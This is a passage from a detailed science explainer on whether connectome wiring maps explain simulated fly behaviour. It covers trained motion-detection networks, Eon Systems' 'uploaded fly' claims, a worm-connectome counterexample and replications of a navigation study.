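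Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of 105 local neurons to 15 percent of its original strength. Across eight odours, a median of 6.8 percent of Kenyon cells then responded, close to the proportion in living flies. They had fixed the rule for choosing the size of this reduction beforehand, but the rule aimed for a realistic proportion of active cells, so the adjusted network is no longer a test of the wiring alone. The simulated fly needed this adjustment to pass the learning test mentioned earlier.

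A wrong transmitter prediction made the problem worse. A pair of large neurons called APL normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, but the software predicted that APL was excitatory. Correcting this error still left the active share at 42 percent, so the feedback loop was the larger problem.

### Between reflex and cognition

These results are the first good evidence for the hybrid path's central assumption. Nobody designed the model's response to Ir94e neurons or its walking circuit, and researchers learned something from running the copied wiring in both cases. But the copied abilities are simple. The feeding and grooming circuits belong on the reflex rung of the ladder described earlier. Comparing sugar with bitter is a basic kind of decision, though experience can't change the outcome because the synapses are fixed in these tests.

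The walking circuit does slightly more than a reflex because it generates a pattern that isn't in its input. But it receives no information about the legs or the ground, so it can't correct a stumble.

The organisation of the fly's nervous system may help explain why these simple behaviours were the first to work. Bates and colleagues estimate that the strongest influences on most motor neurons come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Brain regions for learning and navigation have weaker, more widely spread effects. Rachel Wilson, who worked on the map, suggests in the Transmitter article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that these regions act as "supervisors" of the local circuits. A model based on synapse counts is more likely to correctly predict the effect of a strong, direct pathway than the combined effect of many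 weak ones.

But wiring can sometimes produce more than a reflex. Minnick and colleagues cite an earlier spiking model of part of the fly's navigation centre that reproduced the activity representing the direction the fly is facing. Such an internal compass can keep track of a direction without a constant stimulus, so it is closer to what researchers such as Chittka mean by cognition. The modellers built it from a catalogue of cell types, before a complete map of the brain existed, and the model worked over a wide range of parameters.

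## What does a connectome add to a trained network?

Some failures of the untrained fly models came from values that a wiring map leaves out, such as the true strengths of synapses. In a trained connectome model, the mapped connections stay fixed and a computer searches for these values.

The search uses gradient descent, the same method used to train ordinary AI. The program runs the network on some examples, measures its error and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The error can measure how badly the network performs a task, or how much its activity differs from recordings of real neurons.

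### Motion detection in the fly

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the circuits that detect visual motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They pieced the wiring together from partial maps of the optic lobe, the brain region behind the eye, and assumed that the same local circuit repeats in 721 columns across the field of view.

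Each neuron's voltage V_i follows this equation:

τ_i · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_i^rest + Σ_j w_ij · f(V_j) + e_i

The input from light, e_i, is zero except in the photoreceptors. The output of a sending neuron, f(V_j), equals its voltage when that is positive and is otherwise zero. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is:

w_ij = α · σ · N_ij

As in the feeding model described earlier, N_ij is the number of synapses and σ is +1 or −1. Training sets α, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types.

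Suppose a neuron has an output of 10 and excites another through five synapses, with α = 0.1. The second neuron receives 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. If training raises α to 0.11, it receives 5.5. For the same output, a ten-synapse connection between two other neurons of the same types would deliver 11 instead of 10. Training can strengthen both connections, but the ten-synapse connection will always be twice as strong as the five-synapse one.

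The model has 734 free parameters: 604 values of α, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages (one cell type counts twice because the model splits it in two). A network of about this size with unrestricted wiring would have 2.2 billion. Much of that reduction comes from assuming that the circuit repeats and that neurons of the same type are alike. With those assumptions and knowledge of which cell types connect, but without the synapse counts, the model would have had about 55,000 parameters.

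The researchers trained the network on 23 clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion in every frame is known. The network had to estimate how fast and in what direction each part of the image was moving. A small decoder network, trained at the same time, converted the neurons' activity into this estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing an image with an earlier one, and the decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

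The team trained 50 copies of the model and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which it had used in training. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons, the fly's known motion detectors, detect motion, and largely reproduced how they do it. A T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one point in the image and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. When an edge moves in the neuron's preferred direction, the excitation arrives first and the neuron responds, but when the edge moves the other way, the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

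### How much of the wiring mattered

The researchers then withheld some of the measurements and used training to fill in the missing values. They also tried a version with the full wiring and random values for the other parameters.

| Fixed from measurements | Trained on motion? | Light or dark preference | Sensitivity to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, synapse counts and signs | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
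| Connections, synapse counts and signs | No | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect | Yes | Poor | Poor | Poor |

This is good evidence that detailed wiring makes a trained network's neurons behave more like the animal's. But the full wiring and the task together still didn't determine a single solution. In some of the 50 copies, one subtype of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the group with the correct direction and 5.316 for the group with the direction reversed, which is less than half a percent higher. Presumably the decoder learned to interpret a reversed detector almost as well as a correct one.

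In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues found that a network's connections predict its neurons' activity better when the wiring is sparse. They trained artificial networks to recognise digits, then gave new networks the same connections, but not their strengths, and trained them on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. Real brains are sparsely connected, so this is encouraging for predicting neural activity from a wiring map.

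But the detailed wiring doesn't seem to make the network better at its task. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, compared the fly model with two networks that used only the list of which cell types connect. One had five times as many connections as the fly model. The researchers pruned the other to match the fly model's number of connections and trained it further, after which its error in estimating motion was 2 percent lower than the fly model's.

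They next trained a classifier on each network's activity to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer, and disrupted the images with noise, flicker, fog and deliberately misleading textures. Both alternative networks performed better than the fly model under almost every disruption. The fly model needed much less computation than standard motion-detection software, but so did the pruned network. The comparison used only one trained copy of each network, and the pruned network had about 1.5 million adjustable values, compared with 734 in the fly model.

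The fly model was also affected by an illusion that affects real flies. When a moving object switches between light and dark, flies see it moving backwards, and the model's estimate of the chance of a collision dropped at each switch. The illusion reverses the relationship between brightness at neighbouring points, so it would probably affect any detector that relies on that relationship, with or without fly wiring.

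*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. After five training steps, the fly network had an error of 0.514 and a randomly wired one had an error of 0.698, but both had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring. When both started from fresh parameters, the difference disappeared. However, Dhiman stopped after ten steps, and the original model needed about 250,000, so this result doesn't show which network would eventually perform better.

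### An earlier test on mouse cortex

Before complete fly connectomes were available, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, trained a model of mouse primary visual cortex with 51,978 spiking neurons of 111 types. Nobody had a connectome for this area, so the model's original builders generated the connections at random, using measured probabilities that depend on cell class, cortical layer and the distance between neurons.

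The model performed five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, telling apart slightly different orientations, detecting changes in natural images and in striped patterns, and judging whether more cues had appeared on the left or the right. Its answers came from groups of 30 neurons in one of the deeper layers. Before training, its average accuracy was close to the chance level of 42 percent. After gradient descent adjusted the existing synapses, it reached 94.28 percent. Mice score roughly 60 to 85 percent on similar tasks, but they face longer delays.

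Another result makes the cortical wiring look less important. Accuracy reached 86.99 percent when the researchers left the network untrained and instead trained output units connected to every neuron. A large and varied enough network produces so many different responses to an image that training an output unit can often produce a useful combination of them, whatever the network was built for. Bottom-up models such as Blue Brain's might also appear to perform tasks if researchers added trained outputs.

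Chen and colleagues did find a benefit from the cortex's general layout. The model nearly reached its best accuracy after four passes through the training data. When they replaced its layered, mostly short-range wiring with random connections, it learned much more slowly and never became as accurate. In the layered model, corrections from an error reached nearby neurons first instead of spreading through the whole network at once, which may have helped it learn. The model also tolerated noise better than convolutional networks, a standard type for image recognition, which were more accurate on clean digits but got worse much faster when the researchers added noise to the images.

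Researchers have since trained complete connectomes, which lets them test specific wiring instead of a statistical description.

### A whole fly brain that learns to walk

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the FlyWire map to control a simulated fly body. Each neuron has a state of 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At each step, each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and sign. A small trained network, shared by all neurons, then updates the neuron's state using a few trainable numbers specific to that neuron.

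A trained input network compresses 1,253 measurements into a short code for the sensory neurons. The measurements include joint angles, touch, vision and the path the fly should follow. A trained output network turns the states of the brain's output neurons into 59 commands for the body. FlyWire does not include the nerve cord, so the output network also has to help coordinate the legs.

The controller first learned by imitating an ordinary neural network that could already control walking. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards good movement and adjusts the parameters to produce more of it. After training, the simulated fly could start walking, keep a straight course and turn. With separate training, it could also fly, although a built-in pattern generator supplied the basic wingbeat.

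The researchers trained several other networks in the same way. The table gives the error in the body's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
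| Random, all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The rewired network kept the number of connections into and out of each neuron, but it lacked synapse counts and signs. In their main comparison, Jin and colleagues set it against a connectome that had both. The connectome version with equal connections is a fairer match. It still beat the rewired network in all four conditions, but its lead in the sharpest turn was about 2.6 degrees instead of 5.3. The team seems to have tested only one rewired network, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between rewirings.

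During imitation, the connectome's error also fell faster than the other networks' and ended lower. It therefore needed fewer training steps, but each step took longer and used more memory than in the ordinary network, so training didn't necessarily require less computing overall.

There is much less evidence that the controller's activity resembles a fly's. Different classes of neuron developed distinct patterns of activity, which didn't happen in the random network. The team says these patterns are consistent with experiments but didn't measure how closely they match. It also treated glutamate as excitatory. The feeding model in the previous section worked properly only when glutamate was inhibitory, so many of the controller's synapses probably have the wrong sign.

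### Addition and language

A fly's wiring seems to help a trained network with arithmetic, which is more surprising than if it helped with walking, since flies have circuits for walking. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, took the 25.6 million connections of the MaleCNS map, ignored their signs and synapse counts, and trained the strength of each one. Networks with the real wiring got 92.77 percent of new addition problems with answers up to 100 right, while rewired networks averaged 67.93 percent.

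In a second task, the network received signals from two simulated events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure followed by weak movement. It had to match each sequence to the correct description rather than one with the order reversed. The network with the real wiring scored 61.59 percent, and the rewired networks scored 44.17 percent. Chance is about 17 percent. In a larger comparison, the real wiring beat all 20 rewired networks. If wiring made no difference, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first.

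Flies didn't evolve to add two-digit numbers, and the researchers randomly chose which neurons received the digits, so the advantage probably comes from some general property of the network. One candidate is reciprocity. In the real map, 30 percent of connections are matched by one running in the opposite direction, compared with only about 0.5 percent in the rewired networks. Cho and colleagues suggest testing rewired networks that preserve such properties. If those networks did as well as the real map, an engineer could copy the property without copying the fly's exact wiring.

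### Training on one map and testing on another

The fly's internal compass is a smaller circuit, with 409 to 434 neurons depending on the map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Yad trained the real wiring and 30 rewired versions to remember a direction. The real wiring beat 24 of the rewired versions. If it had no advantage, it would still do at least that well about 23 percent of the time.

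Their new experiment used maps of four flies. Networks trained on each map remembered a direction to within about 2 degrees. The researchers then moved the trained parameters to another fly's wiring, and the typical error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as guessing. Strengthening or weakening every connection by 1 percent, without changing the map, raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

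Networks trained with added noise were less precise but somewhat easier to move from one connectome map to another. Refitting about 30 values, one per cell type, then recovered most of the lost accuracy when both maps came from the same fly and differed only in how researchers had filtered weak connections. Refitting helped much less when the maps came from different flies, and the typical error afterward was still 57 degrees.

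Every healthy fly has a working compass even though wiring differs between flies, so real brains must compensate somehow. The trained network's settings instead depended on small details of one map, including errors made in reconstructing it. Anyone who builds a network from a connectome would need to test the result on other maps or keep adjusting the network as it runs.

### Learning from recordings alone

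Modellers who only want to predict neural activity may not need a connectome. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network for the MICrONS project on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, without giving it any wiring data. Its shared core learned from more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, its behaviour and its individual neurons.

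A prediction score of 1 is the best possible given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the model reached 0.65 on new videos after less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The core also helped with types of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots.

Wang and colleagues found that the features the model learned for each neuron also helped to identify the neuron's anatomical type. Related studies used the model to predict which neurons connect. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* combines a model of this kind with the MICrONS wiring map, and reports that neurons tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send them signals do.

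The fly motion model predicted the activity of neurons that nobody had recorded for it, while the mouse model needs recordings from every neuron it predicts. The mouse model's internal units also don't correspond to real cells, so a researcher can't remove a particular synapse and see what changes. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passively observing a brain often isn't enough to determine a model's parameters.

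### A useful starting point or an interchangeable network?

These results support two views of the connectome. One is that starting with evolved wiring lets a network learn from less data or arrive at more brain-like solutions. The other is that performance depends mostly on training, and many kinds of wiring would work.

The second view is clearly right that fly wiring isn't necessary. The walking controller learned from an ordinary network that could already walk, and the pruned motion network matched the fly model without the fly's detailed connections. But a head start can be valuable even if other networks eventually perform as well. In the walking, addition and language experiments, networks with connectome wiring did better than rewired networks given the same training, though other groups still need to repeat each experiment.

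Differences between the control networks may explain part of the disagreement. The rewired networks in the walking, addition and language experiments kept the number of connections per neuron but lost nearly all other structure. In the motion experiment, the control networks kept the same connections between cell types and linked only nearby columns, and they did as well as the real wiring. The mouse cortex model also benefited from its layers and short connections, although it didn't copy individual synapses.

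Much of the practical benefit therefore probably comes from coarse organisation. That would suit the hybrid path, because engineers could copy a few general patterns without a complete map. The compass result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since six networks that kept only the connection counts did at least as well as the real one. The detailed wiring also clearly helped with a different goal, predicting what individual neurons do.

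A better test would train many rewired networks that keep cell types, distances and reciprocal connections, and compare them with the real wiring on the same task. Researchers can also try a connectome from a different animal, as in the next section's experiment, where a worm's wiring controls a fly's body.

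## When a simulated fly walks and finds food, how much is due to its wiring?

In the simulated flies that attracted attention in 2026, ready-made controllers moved the legs, and a hand-written rule steered the fly in the most successful navigation experiment. The wiring supplied simpler things, including reflexes, a feeding response and a signal that amounts to "approach".

### The body and its controllers

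Most of these experiments use a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. It has 87 independent joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program, MuJoCo, calculates how the body moves when its joints exert force and its feet touch the ground. Another simulated body, flybody, can fly as well as walk.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that such models often treat body parts as rigid and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Modellers also often have to choose how strongly a motor command acts on a joint, such as how far ten spikes should move a leg, because this is difficult to measure in an animal and a connectome doesn't include it.

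NeuroMechFly comes with controllers that make the simulated fly walk. One of them combines a rhythm generator for the legs with reflexes that help the fly recover when it stumbles. A program can steer the fly just by having this controller shorten the steps on one side.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, a San Francisco company called Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. The company's chief executive announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure presumably comes from earlier tests of the brain model Eon used, the 2024 FlyWire model. But those tests involved no body, so they don't measure how accurately the simulated fly behaves.

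Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system works. It repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. The program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. For example, dust on the antennae activates touch-sensitive neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
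3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that the team chose by hand. One type sets the forward speed, two types steer, another starts grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers turn these signals into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's fly uses only a few of the descending neurons and has no nerve cord to turn their signals into leg movements. The team also set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The simulation includes a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behaviour.

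Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a thought experiment, but it is convincing because the controllers can already perform each action. The brain model may still have selected the right action for the right reason, but the video adds little to the earlier evidence for that.

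Eon's technical post was much more cautious than its publicity. In it, Eon described the simulated fly as a research and demonstration platform, and warned against treating it as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Eon also acknowledged that the model mostly lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who led the 2024 brain model, went further in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

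Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser, had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for researchers to agree on definitions and criteria for success. Andregg replied to critics that there are different levels of uploading. But as Preserving Hope points out, the 2024 brain model would then have been a partial upload even before Eon gave it a body. Eon's fly is a simulation by the definitions used earlier.

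### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd counterexample. They connected the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly and made the fly walk realistically.

The simulated fly had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. The researchers sent these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random mapping, so a leg sensor might connect to a neuron that normally detects chemicals. They kept the worm's synapses fixed. An artificial neural network called the decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 leg actuators. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning to imitate recorded movements of real flies.

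Some simple trigonometry helps explain why this can work. Suppose the activity of two worm neurons follows sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), so both rise and fall once per stride but a quarter of a cycle apart. A decoder can combine them into a rhythm with any timing φ:

sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ · sin(ωt) + sin φ · cos(ωt)

If φ is 180 degrees, the weights are −1 and 0, and the leg moves in opposition to the first. Walking insects often move their legs in two alternating groups of three, so two suitable signals are enough for the basic pattern. Brunton and colleagues explain that the activity of the worm's neurons was cyclic because the body's sensors were driving them while the legs stepped. The neurons therefore didn't have to generate the rhythm themselves.

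The journal *eLife* assessed the work as "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim as "solid", but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. The reviewers mainly objected that the researchers had not tried a shuffled worm connectome or a random network. Brunton and colleagues predicted that a random network would do equally well but did not test this. Their prediction is plausible because the rewired fly networks that Jin and colleagues trained also learned to walk, though less accurately than the network with the real wiring.

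One reviewer questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms crawl rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit. If so, shuffling the worm's connectome should slow learning or make the walking worse. The reviewer also suspected that the worm's connectome would work poorly for other tasks, such as navigating by sight.

The comparison with Eon isn't exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts of its system, but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen connections to controllers that had learned to imitate flies. In both cases, however, a component outside the connectome supplied the ability to walk. The sphinx therefore shows that realistic walking can't prove that a fly connectome contributes to such a model, but it doesn't rule out a contribution.

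### Navigation without training

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues connected the same BANC network they had tested without a body to NeuroMechFly, using fixed rules instead of a trained decoder. Every 50 milliseconds, their program converted dark shapes, such as walls, and the odour on each side of the head into sensory activity, then ran the network and counted the spikes.

These spikes affected the body in two main ways. Activity in the leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's steps, although NeuroMechFly's own controller generated the stepping. The program also read 104 output neurons of the mushroom body, the learning centre that contains the Kenyon cells. In real flies, activating some of these neurons causes approach and activating others causes avoidance. The program subtracted the avoidance neurons' spikes from the approach neurons' spikes and scaled the result to get a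 single number, v, which the team called the valence.

When v is positive, the program applies this rule to the legs on the side with more odour:

relative step size = 1 − 0.8 · e · v

Here e depends on the difference in odour between the two sides and ranges from 0 to 1. Shorter steps on one side turn the fly towards that side. When v is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side, so the fly turns away. The relative step size can't fall below 0.3. A second rule steers the fly away from walls.

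Twenty simulated flies each searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. With the real wiring, they found an average of 30.25 sources, or 95 percent. Flies with a rewired network found only 18 percent. Flies with the mushroom body removed found 3.45 sources, not many more than the 2.20 found by walking at random.

The team also ran the replay test described earlier, with the starting direction rotated by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent when the senses worked. So the fly was correcting its course as it walked, but the odour rule could have made the corrections, because it was based directly on the difference in odour between left and right.

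The most revealing experiment used a smaller arena with three sources behind a wall. The intact fly found all three, a fly without its mushroom body found none, and the rewired fly averaged 0.10. When the researchers fixed v at 1.44, close to its usual value in the intact fly, the fly without a mushroom body now found all three and the rewired fly averaged 2.55. When they fixed v at 0 in the intact fly, it walked normally but found nothing.

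### What the odour rule contributed

The rule is extremely sensitive to small differences in odour. If d is the difference between the two sides divided by their mean, then:

e = tanh[(500d)²]

If the left side has 1 percent more odour, 500d is 5 and e is practically 1. The intact network's average v of 1.41 would give a step size of 1 − 0.8 × 1.41 = −0.13, which is below the lower limit, so the left legs take steps 0.3 times their normal size and the fly turns sharply to the left. The rewired network's average v of 0.11 gives a step size of 0.91, so the fly hardly turns.

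The network receives much weaker information about direction. With the same 1 percent difference, the program makes the odour receptors fire about 120.8 times a second on the left and 119.2 times on the right. The rule therefore turns the fly almost as sharply as it can in response to a difference that barely changes the network's input.

The network's contribution also hardly varied. Across all 180 runs with the real wiring, the average output of the mushroom body stayed between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per 50-millisecond step. When the odour difference is clear, any v above 0.875 produces the same turn, because the step size has already reached its lower limit. These two facts help explain why a constant could replace the network's signal.

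The wiring had a clearer effect when Minnick and colleagues switched off both turning rules and stimulated individual descending neurons. Activating DNa01 on the left turned the fly 116 degrees left, and activating it on the right turned the fly 150 degrees right. Real flies also turn towards the stimulated side. In rewired networks, activating either one turned the fly left. But activating DNa02, another steering neuron, on either side had little effect on turning, so the network reproduced only part of the fly's steering system.

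### Learning to avoid an odour

Minnick and colleagues also let the simulated fly learn. In real flies, dopamine weakens synapses between Kenyon cells and certain output neurons when an odour comes with punishment. The researchers imitated this with an artificial reinforcement signal, which they switched on during training. While it was on, each affected synapse weakened by:

η · e_K · s

Here e_K is a fading record of the Kenyon cell's recent spikes, s is the number of spikes from the output neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. The fly walked through the odour in six training episodes of six seconds each. All 20 flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards. Training had lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, so the rule now steered them away from the odour.

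However, reinforcement without the odour had the same effect. The earlier tests had shown that most Kenyon cells in this network fire even without an odour, so the signal weakened their synapses in either case. When the experiment was repeated with the adjusted network from those tests, flies trained with the odour avoided it, but all 20 flies that received reinforcement alone still reached the source.

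This is real learning by the standard used earlier. The network also had to carry the odour signal to the output neurons through several layers of mapped connections. But the result depended on two further choices by the researchers, who applied reinforcement mainly to synapses that promote approach and subtracted avoidance spikes from approach spikes when calculating v.

Both choices have support from experiments on real flies, and both were necessary. When the unadjusted network's program added up all the output neurons' spikes and reinforcement reached every compartment of the mushroom body, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour. When the program used the subtraction but reinforcement still reached every compartment, the valence fell almost to zero and the flies mostly walked past the odour. All the training conditions used the real wiring, so they can't show whether a rewired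 network could learn the same thing.

### Rebuilding the navigation experiment

In November 2026, Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt the navigation system from its published description. The table gives the average number of sources found, out of 32.

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 |
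| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, v fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Rewired, v fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, v fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

With the odour rule off, the real wiring did no better than a random walk, even though the network still produced its full valence. Damaging or rewiring the network made almost no difference when the rule was on and v was fixed.

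The rebuild found 71 percent of the sources, compared with 95 percent in the original, and missed the accuracy target that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. The published description didn't specify some details, such as the arena layouts, and different choices may explain the gap. But the original team's experiment with a fixed valence supports the same conclusion, so that conclusion is unlikely to be a product of the rebuild.

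Muñoz Arias also ran the MaleCNS map in the same system. This time, the program rescaled v separately for each network, so the rewired network kept a high valence of 1.27. The rewired network found 23.6 sources, compared with 19.7 for the real wiring. How important the wiring appears can therefore depend on how the programmer scales v. A rewired network can easily produce a positive v, because 75 of the 104 output neurons count towards approach and only 25 towards avoidance.

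In another version, Muñoz Arias removed the hand-written odour rule and let only descending neurons steer. The BANC fly found 5.0 sources and the MaleCNS fly 3.9. Replaying their commands without the senses worked about as well, finding 4.4 and 4.9, so the flies were not using odour to navigate. This doesn't prove the real wiring lacks a navigation circuit, because the model omits much of the biology and used only three types of descending neuron to control walking. In a separate test with a strong odour beside one antenna, the MaleCNS fly turned towards it after Muñoz Arias added a fourth type to the steering command.

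Minnick and colleagues described the main limitation in their paper before the rebuild appeared. They wrote that the two hand-written rules "set the scope of the embodied claims", and that the navigation tests examine the valence that the connectome supplies to the odour rule. This is a fair answer to the criticism, but elsewhere they concluded that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring", which is a broader claim than their experiment supports.

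The two studies largely agree on what happened. With the original scaling, the real BANC wiring produces a strong approach signal, while a shuffled version produces a weak one. The wiring causes this difference, and learning can reverse the signal. The odour rule compares left with right and steers the fly.

### What worked without a navigation rule

Muñoz Arias found better evidence for the wiring's role in simpler functions. When sugar touched the fly's mouthparts, the proboscis extended in all five runs with each map. When something pushed a leg joint, sensory neurons in the leg activated motor neurons that resisted the push. Circuits for individual legs could also produce a rhythm in a model that used firing rates, but with spiking neurons, at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs were rhythmic.

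The table compares the real wiring with two kinds of shuffled wiring. The feeding and reflex figures come from the MaleCNS map, and the real wiring's rhythm score was the same for both maps. The reflex score is the joint's movement with its motors on divided by its movement with them off, so a lower score means stronger resistance.

| Function | Real wiring | Connections shuffled within cell types | Synapse counts shuffled |
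|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, MN9 spikes per second | 51 | 51 to 54 | 0 to 4 |
| Joint reflex, relative movement | 0.29 to 0.51 | 0.60 to 1.01 in both shuffles | 0.60 to 1.01 in both shuffles |
| Leg rhythm, average number of rhythmic legs | 4.75 | 0 to 2.75 | At most 0.25 |

Feeding worked as long as the right types of neuron connected with the right strengths, even if each neuron's exact partners weren't copied. The reflex depended more on these exact partners. Shuffling connections within cell types also moved some of them from one leg to another. When Muñoz Arias kept each connection within its own leg segment, between 1.25 and 5.25 legs were rhythmic, so much of the damage to the leg rhythm came from mixing up the legs.

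Muñoz Arias also replaced the simulated muscles with springs, motors and other devices. The joint reflex still occurred in 39 of 40 tests across the two maps, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second depending on the device. In the walking tests, a ready-made controller moved the legs, so the wiring supplied only the signal to walk.

In flight, two kinds of descending neuron had the expected effects. DNg02 increased the power to the wings, and shuffling the synapse counts halved this effect. DNa04 turned the fly towards the stimulated side at about 400 degrees a second in both maps. In the turning test, though, a trained flight controller kept the fly in the air.

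Neither connectome could keep the body upright. On the ground, the fly stepped with one or two legs at a time and tipped over. Its front legs often alternated when it had sensory feedback, but its six legs never coordinated in a walking pattern. Without the trained flight controller, the flying model tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second.

Muñoz Arias suggests the gaps in wiring maps described earlier may explain some of these failures. The simulated body may also be inaccurate. In free flight, its rotation slowed by half in about half a wingbeat, compared with two wingbeats in real flies, so the nervous system would face a different control problem from a real fly's.

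Other researchers ran similar experiments in 2026. According to Muñoz Arias, Amandeep tested both maps in walking bodies with several kinds of rewired network, and Aldunate Rodríguez listed which behaviours emerged from the MaleCNS map and which did not.

### Rhythm without coordination

A rhythm alone may reveal little about the wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies without a body, using MaleCNS and the earlier map of a male nerve cord. They compared each map with 30 rewired versions. In the final runs, 9 of the 30 rewired versions of MaleCNS were at least as rhythmic as the original, as were 14 of the 30 for the earlier map.

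This seems to contradict the result in the previous table, where shuffling often destroyed the rhythm. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues tried 132 combinations of settings for every network and chose the best for each, while Muñoz Arias tested the real and shuffled networks with the same strength of command. A shuffled network may be able to oscillate but need different settings.

Guan and colleagues chose the settings that produced the best coordination between opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint. They scored coordination as the correlation between the activity of two opposing groups, with the sign reversed. If one group is active whenever the other is silent, the correlation is close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Pairs that were hardly active scored zero.

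The real MaleCNS wiring scored an average of 0.31 across 20 muscle pairs, while none of its 30 rewired networks scored above 0.14. The other map scored 0.17, and its rewired versions scored at most 0.08. The effect was strongest at the joint where the leg meets the body.

The researchers traced this coordination to a pattern called reciprocal innervation, in which neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opposite. Both real maps had this pattern, but none of the rewired networks did. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups, the muscles began to act together instead of alternating, even when each motor neuron's total excitation and inhibition barely changed. The effect met all of the researchers' preset criteria in MaleCNS but missed some in the other map.

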